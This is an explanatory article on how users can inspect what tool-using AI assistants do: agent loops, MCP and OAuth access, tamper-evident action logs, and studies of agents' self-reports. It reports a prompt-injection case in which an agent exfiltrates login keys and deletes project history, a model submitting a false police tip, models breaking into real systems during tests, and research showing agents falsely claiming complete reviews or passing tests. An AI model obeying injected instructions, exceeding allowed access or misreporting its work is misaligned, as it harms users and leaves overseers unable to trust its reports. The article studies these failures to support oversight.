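# Transparency and inspectability of AI assistants that act across several software tools

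## How an assistant works across several programs, and what it means to inspect it

An AI assistant, or agent, is a language model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can act in other software on a user's behalf. It can read mail, change a booking, edit a file or pay a bill. Between the user's request and the assistant's reply, it may take one action or a few hundred, in programs that belong to different companies. The user often sees only what the assistant or its interface puts on the screen. Work on transparency and inspectability deals with what a person can find out about these actions and what the person can then do.

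In the 1990s, long before the technology worked well, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether people should operate programs directly or have an "interface agent" issue the commands for them (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*). Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, attribute the difference between the narrow agents of that period and today's to two advances. Language models can take in and produce open-ended text, where earlier agents mostly relied on structured inputs and outputs, and they can call on a wide range of other programs. One of the paper's examples of what can go wrong is a shopping agent that spends money in ways the buyer never intended or leaks the buyer's credit card number.

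### The loop

A language model on its own only produces output such as text. Before it can move a meeting, an ordinary piece of software has to sit around it: the host program, which runs the model, carries out its requests and returns the results. Each request from the model to another program is a tool call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, a software agent from OpenAI, and assistants that handle mail and travel work on the same pattern:

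1. The host program assembles a prompt, which contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's new request.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs.
3. The host program runs the tool call, provided its settings allow it.
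4. The host program adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it. Then the loop stops and control returns to the user.

The model produces text that requests a change to the calendar, and the host program makes the change. Every action therefore passes through ordinary software that can record it. An action log (the host program's own record of the tool calls) is possible only because of this division of labour. The host program can also control which actions run. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model picks the calls and the developer's settings determine whether they run. When the host program refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries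 another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

The closing message is only one of the model's outputs, and often the least important. Bolin writes that a coding agent's main product is usually the code it has changed on the user's machine, while the final message ("I added the file you asked for") signals that the loop is over. Anthropic's guide gives an example in which a programmer asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the tests, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and closes with a single sentence saying that it has fixed the bug and all three tests pass.

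Whoever builds the interface decides how much the user sees beyond that sentence. According to the guide, developers can handle only the final result, the messages from each step (including the tool calls), or a live stream. A host program can therefore receive the entire sequence and display only one line of it.

In a long task, a few hundred tool calls may reach the limit on how much text a model can process at once. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the host program replaces it with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted and unreadable to the user. Anything the model later writes about its earlier steps is based on that shorter version.

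### How the assistant reaches other services

The host program needs a way to connect to the mail account, the airline and the hotel. One option is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard assistants use to find and call tools that other services offer. MCP has spread fast. In July 2026 its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though downloads are a poor guide to how many people use it.

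Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines the host as the application the user interacts with. The host creates a separate client for each outside service, and each client communicates with exactly one server, the program that makes the service's functions available. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the expected inputs. The model selects from that list. The client then sends a call with the tool's name and the chosen inputs, such as a booking number and a new date, and the server returns a result or an error message that the model can use to try again. The standard recommends that applications show users which tools the model has and when it uses them, and that a person always be able to refuse a call. It does not prescribe an interface, so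 two assistants that follow the protocol can show their users very different amounts of this information.

Most personal accounts also require evidence that their owner agreed to the access. The usual mechanism is OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. In the sequence described in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the server rejects the client's first request and directs the client to an authorization server. The client opens that server's page in a browser, where the user agrees to a set of permissions called scopes. Reading files and writing files might be separate scopes. The authorization server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the client attaches to every later request, so one approval may cover hundreds of requests.

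Where no such connection exists, the assistant can operate the software through the screen. Shome and colleagues describe this as a separate loop, in which the assistant reads the display with a model that handles images, generates a command, and passes it to a controller that simulates a person's input. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a non-profit that maintains login standards), South (2025) warns that assistants of this kind bypass the permission system altogether. OAuth scopes limit what a program may request through the channels built for programs, and an assistant that clicks through a website in the user's logged-in browser doesn't use those channels.

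### Each service keeps a slice, often under the user's name

Whether the assistant uses MCP or operates the screen, its actions can leave traces in the services it uses, such as a changed booking in the airline account or a new meeting time in the calendar. Checking the assistant's work by going through these services one by one works less well than a careful user might expect.

One reason is that, under the architecture of the Model Context Protocol, a server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This is a sensible safeguard, since a hotel doesn't need to read a guest's mail. But it also means that the hotel's history won't show why the booking changed, or what else changed along with it. The full conversation stays with the host program, so a single record of the whole task, if one exists, would have to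 be there.

The other reason is attribution. South notes that when an assistant makes a request on someone's behalf, the receiving service often logs it in a way that nobody can distinguish from the user's own action. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), which a community group of the foundation sent to the American standards agency, gives two examples. Members of the group report that private equity firms vetting acquisitions have assistants enter email and SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, with the partners' own credentials, and that insurance companies have agents make claim decisions while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases, the human's name appears in the logs. The members give no firm names or counts, so their observations establish that the practice exists in serious settings but not how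 common it is.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, already provides for two kinds of token. An impersonation token shows the service only the user, while a delegation token can carry an extra field that identifies the party acting for the user. There is no agreement on how to fill in that field. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications supply the parts but no consistent way to put them together, and proposes that a token should separately identify the client software, the person who gave authority and the actor now using it. The proposal is an individual's draft, and services don't have to follow it.

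An MCP request carries the name and version of the application that sent it, so a service could record that a change came through a particular assistant's software. But the required labels on a request (protocol version, application, capabilities) don't include whether a person pressed a button in that application or the model chose the action. They also don't require the service to pass the information on to the account's owner.

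The people who deal with the assistant may know no more than the services do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, found that most do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. Someone who receives a message from a colleague's account will reasonably assume the colleague wrote it.

### An invented example: moving a trip

Suppose a user has a work trip from Tuesday to Thursday and tells an assistant, "Move my trip one day later." The assistant makes twelve tool calls, using only the connections described above.

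| Call | What the assistant does | What remains in that program's own history |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Reads three emails: the flight confirmation, a note to the hotel, and a thread with a friend about dinner | At most, three messages marked as read |
| 4 | Reads the calendar | Probably nothing |
| 5 | Searches for flights | Probably nothing |
| 6 | Changes the flight to Wednesday | A changed booking in the user's name |
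| 7 | Changes the hotel dates | A changed booking in the user's name |
| 8–9 | Moves two meetings | Two new times, apparently the user's choice |
| 10 | Cancels Wednesday's dinner reservation | A cancellation in the user's name |
| 11 | Messages a colleague about the new dates | A message from the user's account |
| 12 | Saves to memory that the user has a bad back | Nothing in any outside program |

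The assistant made a mistake about the dinner, which was on Wednesday evening in the city the user is visiting. It assumed that the user, who now arrives on Wednesday, would miss the dinner, but the new flight lands at three in the afternoon. The remark about the user's back came from the note asking the hotel for a firm mattress. That remark is now in the assistant's persistent memory, which stores information for later sessions.

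The assistant might have announced a plan before it began, and it will write a message at the end. Together with the host program's log, these make three records of the same work, and they may not agree. The final message might be "Your trip now starts on Wednesday." Bansal and colleagues list whether an agent achieved its goal and whether it caused side effects as separate things a user needs to learn from it, and the trip shows why. The message is accurate about the goal, which was a trip one day later, but it omits the side effects: the cancelled dinner, the message to the colleague and the note about a bad back.

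To discover the mistake from the outside, the user would have to open the restaurant's cancellation, compare its time with the new arrival time in the airline's record, and remember that the two were related. A single ordered list of the twelve calls would put the two lines close together, though the user might still not notice the mistake.

### Four things that "transparent" can mean

Companies and researchers use "transparent" for several different achievements, and an assistant can manage one of them while it fails at the rest.

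Transparency, in the narrow sense, means that the user can see some of what the assistant does. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "process transparency" for the way an agent reveals its plans, actions, tool use and intermediate states. An assistant can easily meet part of this standard. A line of grey text that reads "Updating your bookings" reveals something, and so does a screenshot of the airline's website, but neither lets the user find out about the dinner.

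Inspectability also requires that users can ask their own questions and check the answers against a record the assistant did not write. For example, a user may want to know whether the assistant cancelled anything. If they can only ask the assistant, the reply is another output from the model whose work is in doubt, even if it is honest and accurate. If they can search the host program's log for cancellations or open the restaurant's own confirmation, the work is inspectable on that point. Work can be inspectable on some points and not on others. In most products, a changed flight is probably easier to trace than a remark saved to memory. Bansal and colleagues draw a similar line when they treat helping users verify an agent's behaviour as a separate challenge from keeping them informed. Wu and colleagues had 20 regular users of AI agents review completed tasks and found that checking succeeded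 mainly when people compared several sources of evidence, which requires access to more than one.

A user understands what happened if they know that the dinner is off, that the assistant cancelled it, and that it did so because of a mistaken guess about arrival times. More information does not guarantee this understanding and can hinder it. Shome and colleagues had 31 people try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The agents generally managed the simple tasks set for them, but one of the five obstacles the study identified was an overwhelming amount of communication from the agent. An engineer could fully inspect a complete log of twelve calls in the raw format that programs exchange, but many travellers would find it close to useless.

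Correctability means that the user can reverse the assistant's action, repair its effects or change how the assistant behaves next time. It can exist without understanding, and understanding can exist without it. A user may know exactly what happened to the dinner but be unable to get the table back. Another may never learn what went wrong but still recover the dinner, and lose the new flight, by pressing a button that restores everything to its state an hour ago.

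Neither interpretability research nor developer monitoring is a substitute for any of these. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model that lead to its outputs. Even if they succeeded completely, the traveller would still lack a list of changed bookings, and a host program can keep an excellent log of a model's actions without anyone understanding its internals. Monitoring by the developer or an employer's security team does cover what the assistant did, but the records serve the people who run the system. The OpenID Foundation's group recommends, for instance, that organisations equip agents to report their activity or route their traffic through a central gateway that records it. The company may then have a record of all twelve calls, while the user whose dinner it was has only the sentence about Wednesday.

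### The case for transparency as an argument

Why should a user want any of this? The usual answer is that visible mistakes are mistakes people can fix. Spelled out for a single wrong action, such as the cancelled dinner, the answer depends on five premises:

1. The host program records the act.
2. The record reaches the user.
3. The user finds the error in it.
4. The user finds it in time.
5. The user can put it right.

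If all five premises hold, the error gets corrected. A log entry for call 10 satisfies the first, but it can sit on a company's server for months without satisfying the second. The third requires the traveller to see that a cancellation was wrong. To do that, they must know the arrival time and their own wishes, and the log contains at most one of these. The deadline in the fourth depends on the outside world. Bansal and colleagues hope that good communication will let users catch misconceptions "before irrevocable actions have been taken". For a message to a colleague, that means before the assistant sends it, and for a restaurant table, it means before somebody else books it. The fifth depends on the restaurant as much as on the assistant.

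Because the argument needs every premise, its strength is a product. Write p₁ for the probability that the first premise holds, p₂ for the probability that the second holds given the first, and so on. The probability that the user corrects a given error by this route is then

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

If each factor were 0.9, the result would be about 0.59. If four of them were 0.95 and the other were 0.3, it would be about 0.24, and raising those four to 1 would only increase it to 0.3. These numbers are made up, but the arithmetic shows why people who agree that assistants should be transparent can disagree about what to build. Those who think the record is the weak factor will ask for better logs, while those who think users miss errors even in good logs will want work on how interfaces present the steps, or on making actions reversible.

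The factors also differ from one action to the next, so an assistant has no single score. A moved meeting is easy to see and move back. The note about the user's back causes no visible harm at first, but it may surface months later in a different conversation, when the user has no reason to connect it with a trip.

Some uses of a record need only part of the chain. If the user and the restaurant disagree about who cancelled the table, the first two premises may be enough to settle it, even long after the date of the dinner.

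## Action logs: what a complete record contains and what it proves

Suppose the restaurant insists that the guest cancelled the table, and the guest is sure they didn't. Whether the action log settles the dispute depends on what the host program recorded for that one call. The entry "Cancelled reservation, 16:42" confirms that the assistant cancelled the table, but it doesn't show whether the user had ever permitted cancellations or what led the assistant to make one.

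### The fields of an entry

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system whose entries have eight parts: the action the model proposed, the rules the host program checked, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the data in use at the time, the software versions, and any agent that delegated the work. Each entry records the proposed action and the command separately because the host program can block or change a call before it runs. The approval part includes the wording of the approval prompt so that a later reader can judge what the person agreed to.

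An entry for call 10 in the trip example, with invented details, might look like this:

| Field | Entry for call 10 |
|---|---|
| Position and time | Entry 10, Monday 16:42:07 |
| Who asked | The user's account, signed in on their phone |
| Who acted | The travel assistant, software version 4.1 |
| Task | "Move my trip one day later" |
| Tool and arguments | "Cancel reservation" at the restaurant's booking service; reservation R-2291 |
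| Permission | Standing rule "changes to bookings: allow"; no approval prompt |
| Result | Table for two, Wednesday 19:30, cancelled; confirmation C-7714 |
| Earlier data | Reservation number first appeared in call 3 (the friend's email); results of calls 1–9 in the prompt |
| Hash of previous entry | 3be1 |

The entry is enough to answer the restaurant, since it shows that the assistant cancelled the table under a rule the user had set in advance. The entry and entry 6, which records the flight change, together give the user both of the times they need to spot the mistake.

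Most of these rows are easy to fill in, but the row on earlier data is harder. The host program has the exact text of the prompt and can match the reservation number to the email where it first appeared, but it cannot observe which parts of that text led the model to cancel.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, uses the term execution provenance for a graph of a whole run, in which the nodes are data and steps and labelled links record how they relate. The survey separates what influenced a step from what supports it, because a false belief can cause an action without supporting it. The guess that the user would miss the dinner influenced the cancellation, but the result of call 6 contradicted that guess. A log that records only the order of the calls would omit both facts.

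That guess may appear only in the model's reasoning text, and researchers disagree about whether a log should include such text. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, want developers to log reasoning, including rejected plans. Under their auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions as well as its actions. The longer log is better for the traveller, since it might include the mistaken guess. But the reasoning text would still be the model's account of a cause that the host program never observed, so the log should keep it in a separate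 field labelled as the model's account.

The earlier data matters most when somebody has tampered with the task. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer asks an agent to summarise recent bug reports on a software project. One report contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, reads a file of login keys, sends the contents to an outside address and deletes the project's history. The log shows only tool calls that look legitimate, because the agent ran them with the developer's privileges. If each entry also included the text in the prompt at the time of the call, an investigator could trace the calls back to the bug report.

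Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared queries on their structured entries with plain text search. The structured queries scored 1.0 both for finding which rules the system had checked and for finding who had delegated to whom. Text search had a precision of 0.013 on the first task, meaning that about one result in 77 was relevant, and 0.077 on the second. The perfect scores are unsurprising, because the test used synthetic records and the entries have fields for exactly these questions. The low scores for text search are more informative, since a user with a raw log would probably try text search.

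### How a hash chain exposes a later edit

After a serious mistake, the company that runs an assistant has a motive to alter the log. It could, for example, change entry 10 from "no approval prompt" to "user approved". A hash chain makes such an edit detectable.

A hash function H turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and a small change in the text gives a completely different one. In a chain, the hash of each entry covers the entry's contents eᵢ and the hash before it:

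hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

The symbol ‖ means the two pieces are joined end to end. The next table shows three entries with invented, shortened hashes, and the hashes a checker recomputes after the company has edited entry 10.

| Entry | Original hash | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 9: moves a meeting | 3be1 | 3be1 |
| 10: cancels the dinner | 7c02 | 15bb |
| 11: messages a colleague | e9d8 | 90c3 |

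If the company changes only the text of entry 10, the stored hash, 7c02, no longer matches the text. If the company replaces 7c02 with 15bb, the hash of entry 11 no longer matches, because it was computed using 7c02. The company therefore has to rewrite every hash from entry 10 to the end of the log.

The company can rewrite a log of this size and recompute its hashes instantly, and the new chain will be consistent. The edit can be detected only if someone outside the company kept an original hash from entry 10 or later, such as e9d8, and compares it with the new one. A hash chain stored only on the company's own server therefore gives very little protection against the company.

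Anchoring means storing the latest hash where the log-keeper can't change it. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several ways to do this. They think storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for a firm's internal audits. Two parties who have already agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping service or a public transparency log. In their analysis, publishing the hash on a blockchain makes sense when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral third party. The full system added a median delay of 48 microseconds per entry, and anchoring cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries, so expense is a weak reason to leave it out. A traveller could use a cruder method, such as a daily email containing the latest hash, as long as the assistant that manages their mail can't delete it.

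### What an intact chain leaves open

The *Agent Flight Recorder* design explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the entries it receives but does not guarantee that every action produces one. Actions can easily go unrecorded. For example, if an assistant writes and runs a small program that sends fifty requests, the log may contain only a single "run program" call.

Entries at the end of a log are also vulnerable to deletion. If someone deletes entries 10 to 12, entries 1 to 9 remain in order, and only a person who holds a later entry or hash can tell that anything is missing. Anchoring reduces how much can be deleted undetected, but a company that anchors once an hour can still drop the last fifty minutes of entries.

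A chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. If the booking service returns "cancelled" when the cancellation failed, the log will permanently contain "cancelled". If an intruder controls the host program, they can write anything they like in every entry from then on. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit, which they take from older work on secure logs by Schneier and Kelsey, and promise only to protect entries that predate the break-in. An unbroken, anchored chain is thus good evidence that the log contained these words at that time, but not that the words were true. The best check on their truth is a record that somebody else keeps.

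### Joining the assistant's log to everyone else's

The restaurant has such a record. To compare it with the host program's log, an investigator has to establish that entry 10 in the log refers to the cancellation in the restaurant's system. Here the investigator can match them by the confirmation number, C-7714, which appears in both. Many services return no shared identifier, so the investigator has to match entries by time, which becomes unreliable when an assistant retries a failed call or makes several calls at once.

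Even a matched pair may name different actors, since services often record an assistant's request under the user's name. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that an investigator needs two maps of the same task. The first shows how authority passed from person to program, which in the dinner case was from the user to the company that operates the assistant, then to the assistant, then to the booking service. The second shows how information travelled, from the friend's email and the flight result to the cancellation. In Chen and colleagues' example, the second map traces the agent's hijacking to the bug report, but a service that checks only the first will find nothing wrong, because the developer had granted the access.

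When an assistant hands part of a job to another agent, such as one that specialises in hotels, the record of who authorised what gains another step. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the second agent's log entry include the hash of the entry in which the first agent made the request, along with the limits on what the second agent may do. This links the two logs even though different companies keep them. Where several agents share a task, Bengio and colleagues make whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the record coherent. They also note that some helper agents exist only briefly, which makes a lasting identity for each one impractical.

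Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed much of this early, in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They recommended identifiers that mark a request as coming from an agent, monitoring while the agent works, and activity logs. They expected both the company running the agent and the services it uses to keep logs. The company's log would show how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, and the service's log would show more about the tool's effects. They also foresaw that an agent could avoid the channels built for software by imitating a human visitor.

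Bengio and colleagues report that companies have since built parts of the proposal. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent attaches a cryptographic signature to every web request it sends, so a restaurant's website can verify that the request came from that agent. Google Cloud's Vertex AI Agent Engine gives each agent its own identity and ties it to the environment where the agent runs, so that stolen credentials are useless elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud's ActionTrail records each time someone creates, changes or retrieves a credential. None of the three alone gives the traveller a list of the twelve calls. A signature would show the restaurant that software cancelled the table, but not that the user wanted it cancelled, and it helps in a later dispute only if the restaurant stored it. The credential records could show that an agent obtained access to a booking account, but not what it did there.

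### The more complete the log, the more it exposes

A complete log of the trip contains the friend's email about dinner and the note to the hotel asking for a firm mattress. It duplicates whatever the assistant read, in one place and in date order. In its guidance on secure agents, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, Google treats logs as a target for attackers in their own right and asks companies to secure them separately.

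Redacting the log would remove evidence along with the private information. If the company blanks out the contents of call 3, nobody can later check that the reservation number came from there. Bindschaedler and colleagues try to avoid this problem by splitting each entry in two. A short record holds the time, the tool, the links of the chain and a hash of the contents. The contents are encrypted and stored separately, with a different key for each entry. An auditor investigating three calls out of a thousand receives three keys, and can use the hashes to confirm that the company hasn't altered the contents of those calls. Because the chain covers only the hash of the contents, the company could also delete the friend's email later without breaking the chain.

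The protection has limits. The system derives the keys for all entries in a batch from one key, so a court that compels the company to surrender that key can read the whole batch. A hash can also reveal short or predictable contents. If a record holds only the hash of a restaurant's name, anyone with a list of the city's restaurants can hash each name and look for the match.

Logs may need to be kept long after an agent has finished because, as Chan and colleagues point out, its effects can appear much later. For example, the remark about the user's back is now in the assistant's memory and could affect later tasks. Privacy and customer demand are reasons to keep logs for less time. When Chan and colleagues wrote, some providers were already offering businesses model access without logging, though Google's version kept records for 72 hours. Under that schedule, a traveller who discovered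 the missing dinner on the fourth day would have no log to check.

### Who can read it, and what the law requires

Chan and colleagues suggest that access should vary in how much detail a person sees (totals, entries without names, or full entries) and how many entries they see (all of them, those that match a search, or specific ones on request). A regulator who wants to know how often assistants cancel bookings needs only totals. A user needs full detail, but only on their own entries.

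In practice, the vendor has the best access to the log because it runs the host program, as do the employer's administrators in a workplace. An administrator who reviews the business trip will also read about the dinner. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, calls for a ledger of actions that users can audit, so that they needn't approve every step. Bengio and colleagues also make agent developers responsible for building an interface where users can inspect what an agent did for them. These are recommendations, so a vendor can keep an excellent log without giving users a way to inspect it.

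The law does not fill that gap. Bengio and colleagues identify Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act as the most explicit rule on the subject. It requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers of these systems and organisations that use them, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. "High-risk" covers listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. An assistant that reschedules a trip would not normally count as high-risk, but it might if an employer used it to rank job applicants.

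The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the start for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer hold. The three articles require companies to keep logs but give the traveller no right to read them. European data protection law is a more promising route. It lets people request a copy of their personal data, which Chan and colleagues think may include agent logs.

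### The Philadelphia police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out as part of an automated test. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the site's form to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

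The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the submission in the site's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Record-keeping worked here. The site had stored the tip, and Anthropic reconstructed what the model had done and what its instructions were. But for most of those weeks, nobody recognised the entry as a problem. The spam label limited the harm by keeping the tip away from detectives, but it also made people less likely to look at the message and wonder who had sent it.

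An automatic alarm would have needed careful design to do better. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. An alarm for forbidden actions could therefore easily have failed to trigger. A search for web addresses ending in .gov could also have missed the police site, whose address ends in .com. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms as one of four categories of unintended action. This category is easy to search for once someone has thought of it.

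An earlier investigation illustrates how much reading a log review may involve. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns security tests in which Claude models, told that they were in a simulation without internet access, broke into real outside systems. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found that set in August only because they were assembling material for METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude itself reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

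The company held the records of the fourth incident all along but didn't notice it for about seven months, and then found it by accident. The wider search shows that software can search more logs than any team of people could read, but that search could start from a pattern a machine can recognise, such as a public internet address. A cancelled restaurant booking has no such pattern, so to flag entry 10 as an error, a human or machine reviewer would have to know that the user still wanted to go to dinner.

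## What the assistant says it did

Most users will never open the log. They read the assistant's self-report, the closing message, which in the trip example was "Your trip now starts on Wednesday." Research on trust in automation developed around displays such as fuel gauges, where an engineer decides what the gauge measures and can test it against the tank. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that agents are different because the system that did the work also writes the account of it. In the trip example, the model that wrongly guessed the user would miss dinner also determines whether the closing message mentions the dinner.

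### Three records and four measures

Besides the action log and the self-report, an assistant may leave a stated plan, which is a description of what it will do, written before it acts. The model writes the plan and the self-report but not the log, so a researcher can check both against the log.

Suppose the assistant began the trip task with a four-step plan: find a Wednesday flight, change the flight, change the hotel, and ask the user about anything that clashes. The log contains the first three steps in that order, but no question to the user, because the assistant cancelled the dinner without asking.

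Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define divergence as the share of the plan that the log fails to match:

Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the sequence of planned steps, |P| is the number of planned steps, and L is the sequence of logged actions. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of steps that appears in both P and L in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here LCS is 3 and |P| is 4, so divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

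Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

Om(L, R) = 1 − (logged actions the report R mentions) / (all logged actions)

If the closing message were "I've moved your flight and hotel and rescheduled your two meetings", it would mention four of the twelve calls, and omission would be 1 − 4/12 = 0.67. That score doesn't show that the dinner cancellation was left out. The message "I've moved your flight and hotel, cancelled Wednesday's dinner and told your colleague" also mentions four calls and scores 0.67, but it would let the user try to get the table back.

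To measure recoverability, the researchers give a second model only the report and have it list the kinds of action the report implies. They compare that list with the log using F1, a score that penalises both wrong guesses and missed actions and equals 1 for a perfect match.

Repair measures whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work:

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

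If the assistant reported that it had found a flight, changed the flight, changed the hotel and checked with the user about clashes, all four statements would match the plan and three would match the log. Repair would be 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

The trip calculations treat every step as distinct, but for divergence, recoverability and repair, the study sorts steps into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running a command. Changing a hotel and cancelling a dinner could therefore count as the same type of step.

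### What coding agents' reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich applied these measures to SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Omission averaged 0.906, meaning that a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Recoverability averaged 0.202, so a reader with only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

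Omissions in the agent's report were hardly a sign that the developer would later change or remove its code, since omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

The agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Their reports did not generally favour the plan over the log, and the median repair score was exactly zero. But repair scores tended to be higher when the agents diverged more from their plans (a rank correlation of 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret this as the reports drifting back towards the plan when the agent has abandoned it.

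Part of that pattern follows from the definitions. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any steps the report shares with the plan are also in the log. Repair can therefore be positive only when divergence is above zero. Controlling for the lengths of the three records, as the researchers did, does not remove this constraint. The drift may well be real, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

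The study cannot establish how often reports are false. Where simple matching rules could not settle a claim, a model decided whether the log supported it. The researchers then coded 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model found support for 67% of them, compared with 36% in the hand coding. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The matching process labelled 35.3% of all claims unsupported, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from that figure. The omission result still holds, because matching claims to actions too readily would make reports look more complete than they were.

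### False claims and undisclosed gaps

An assistant's report of its work can be false as well as incomplete. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich coded by hand, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log contained only text searches through the test files and no test run.

*MCAIR* (2026) uses two yes-or-no judgements to define one such fault. A report is unfaithful if it says or strongly implies that the agent completed the task, and the record does not support that claim. An agent that used a substitute method and said so counts as faithful. By this test, the traveller's report could leave out the dinner and still be faithful.

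An undisclosed gap falls between the two faults, because the report contains nothing false but lets the reader assume that the work is complete. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) counted gaps and false claims separately in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs or auditing the code of a billing service. Each set of files was small enough for the model to process in full. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results.

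Agents missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with the agent explicitly claiming to have reviewed everything, 27.5% ended with a report that didn't mention the gap, and only about a fifth ended with the agent admitting it.

The researchers planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was unfinished.

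Smyth and colleagues deliberately made these tasks demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary requests. When the researchers required six of the models to share the job with helper agents, coverage improved, but reports still hid the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model.

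They suspect that training is the cause but did not test this. If a grader sees only the final message, a convincing claim to have finished earns the same reward as finishing. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier o3 model, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

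The best estimate of how often reports on real work contain unfaithful claims comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat and compared each with the session's records. They found that 37.24% of the reports had at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not support. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true.

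Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3%, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing substantial work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done," but it had uploaded to the wrong repository. Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time, although the median time was under six minutes.

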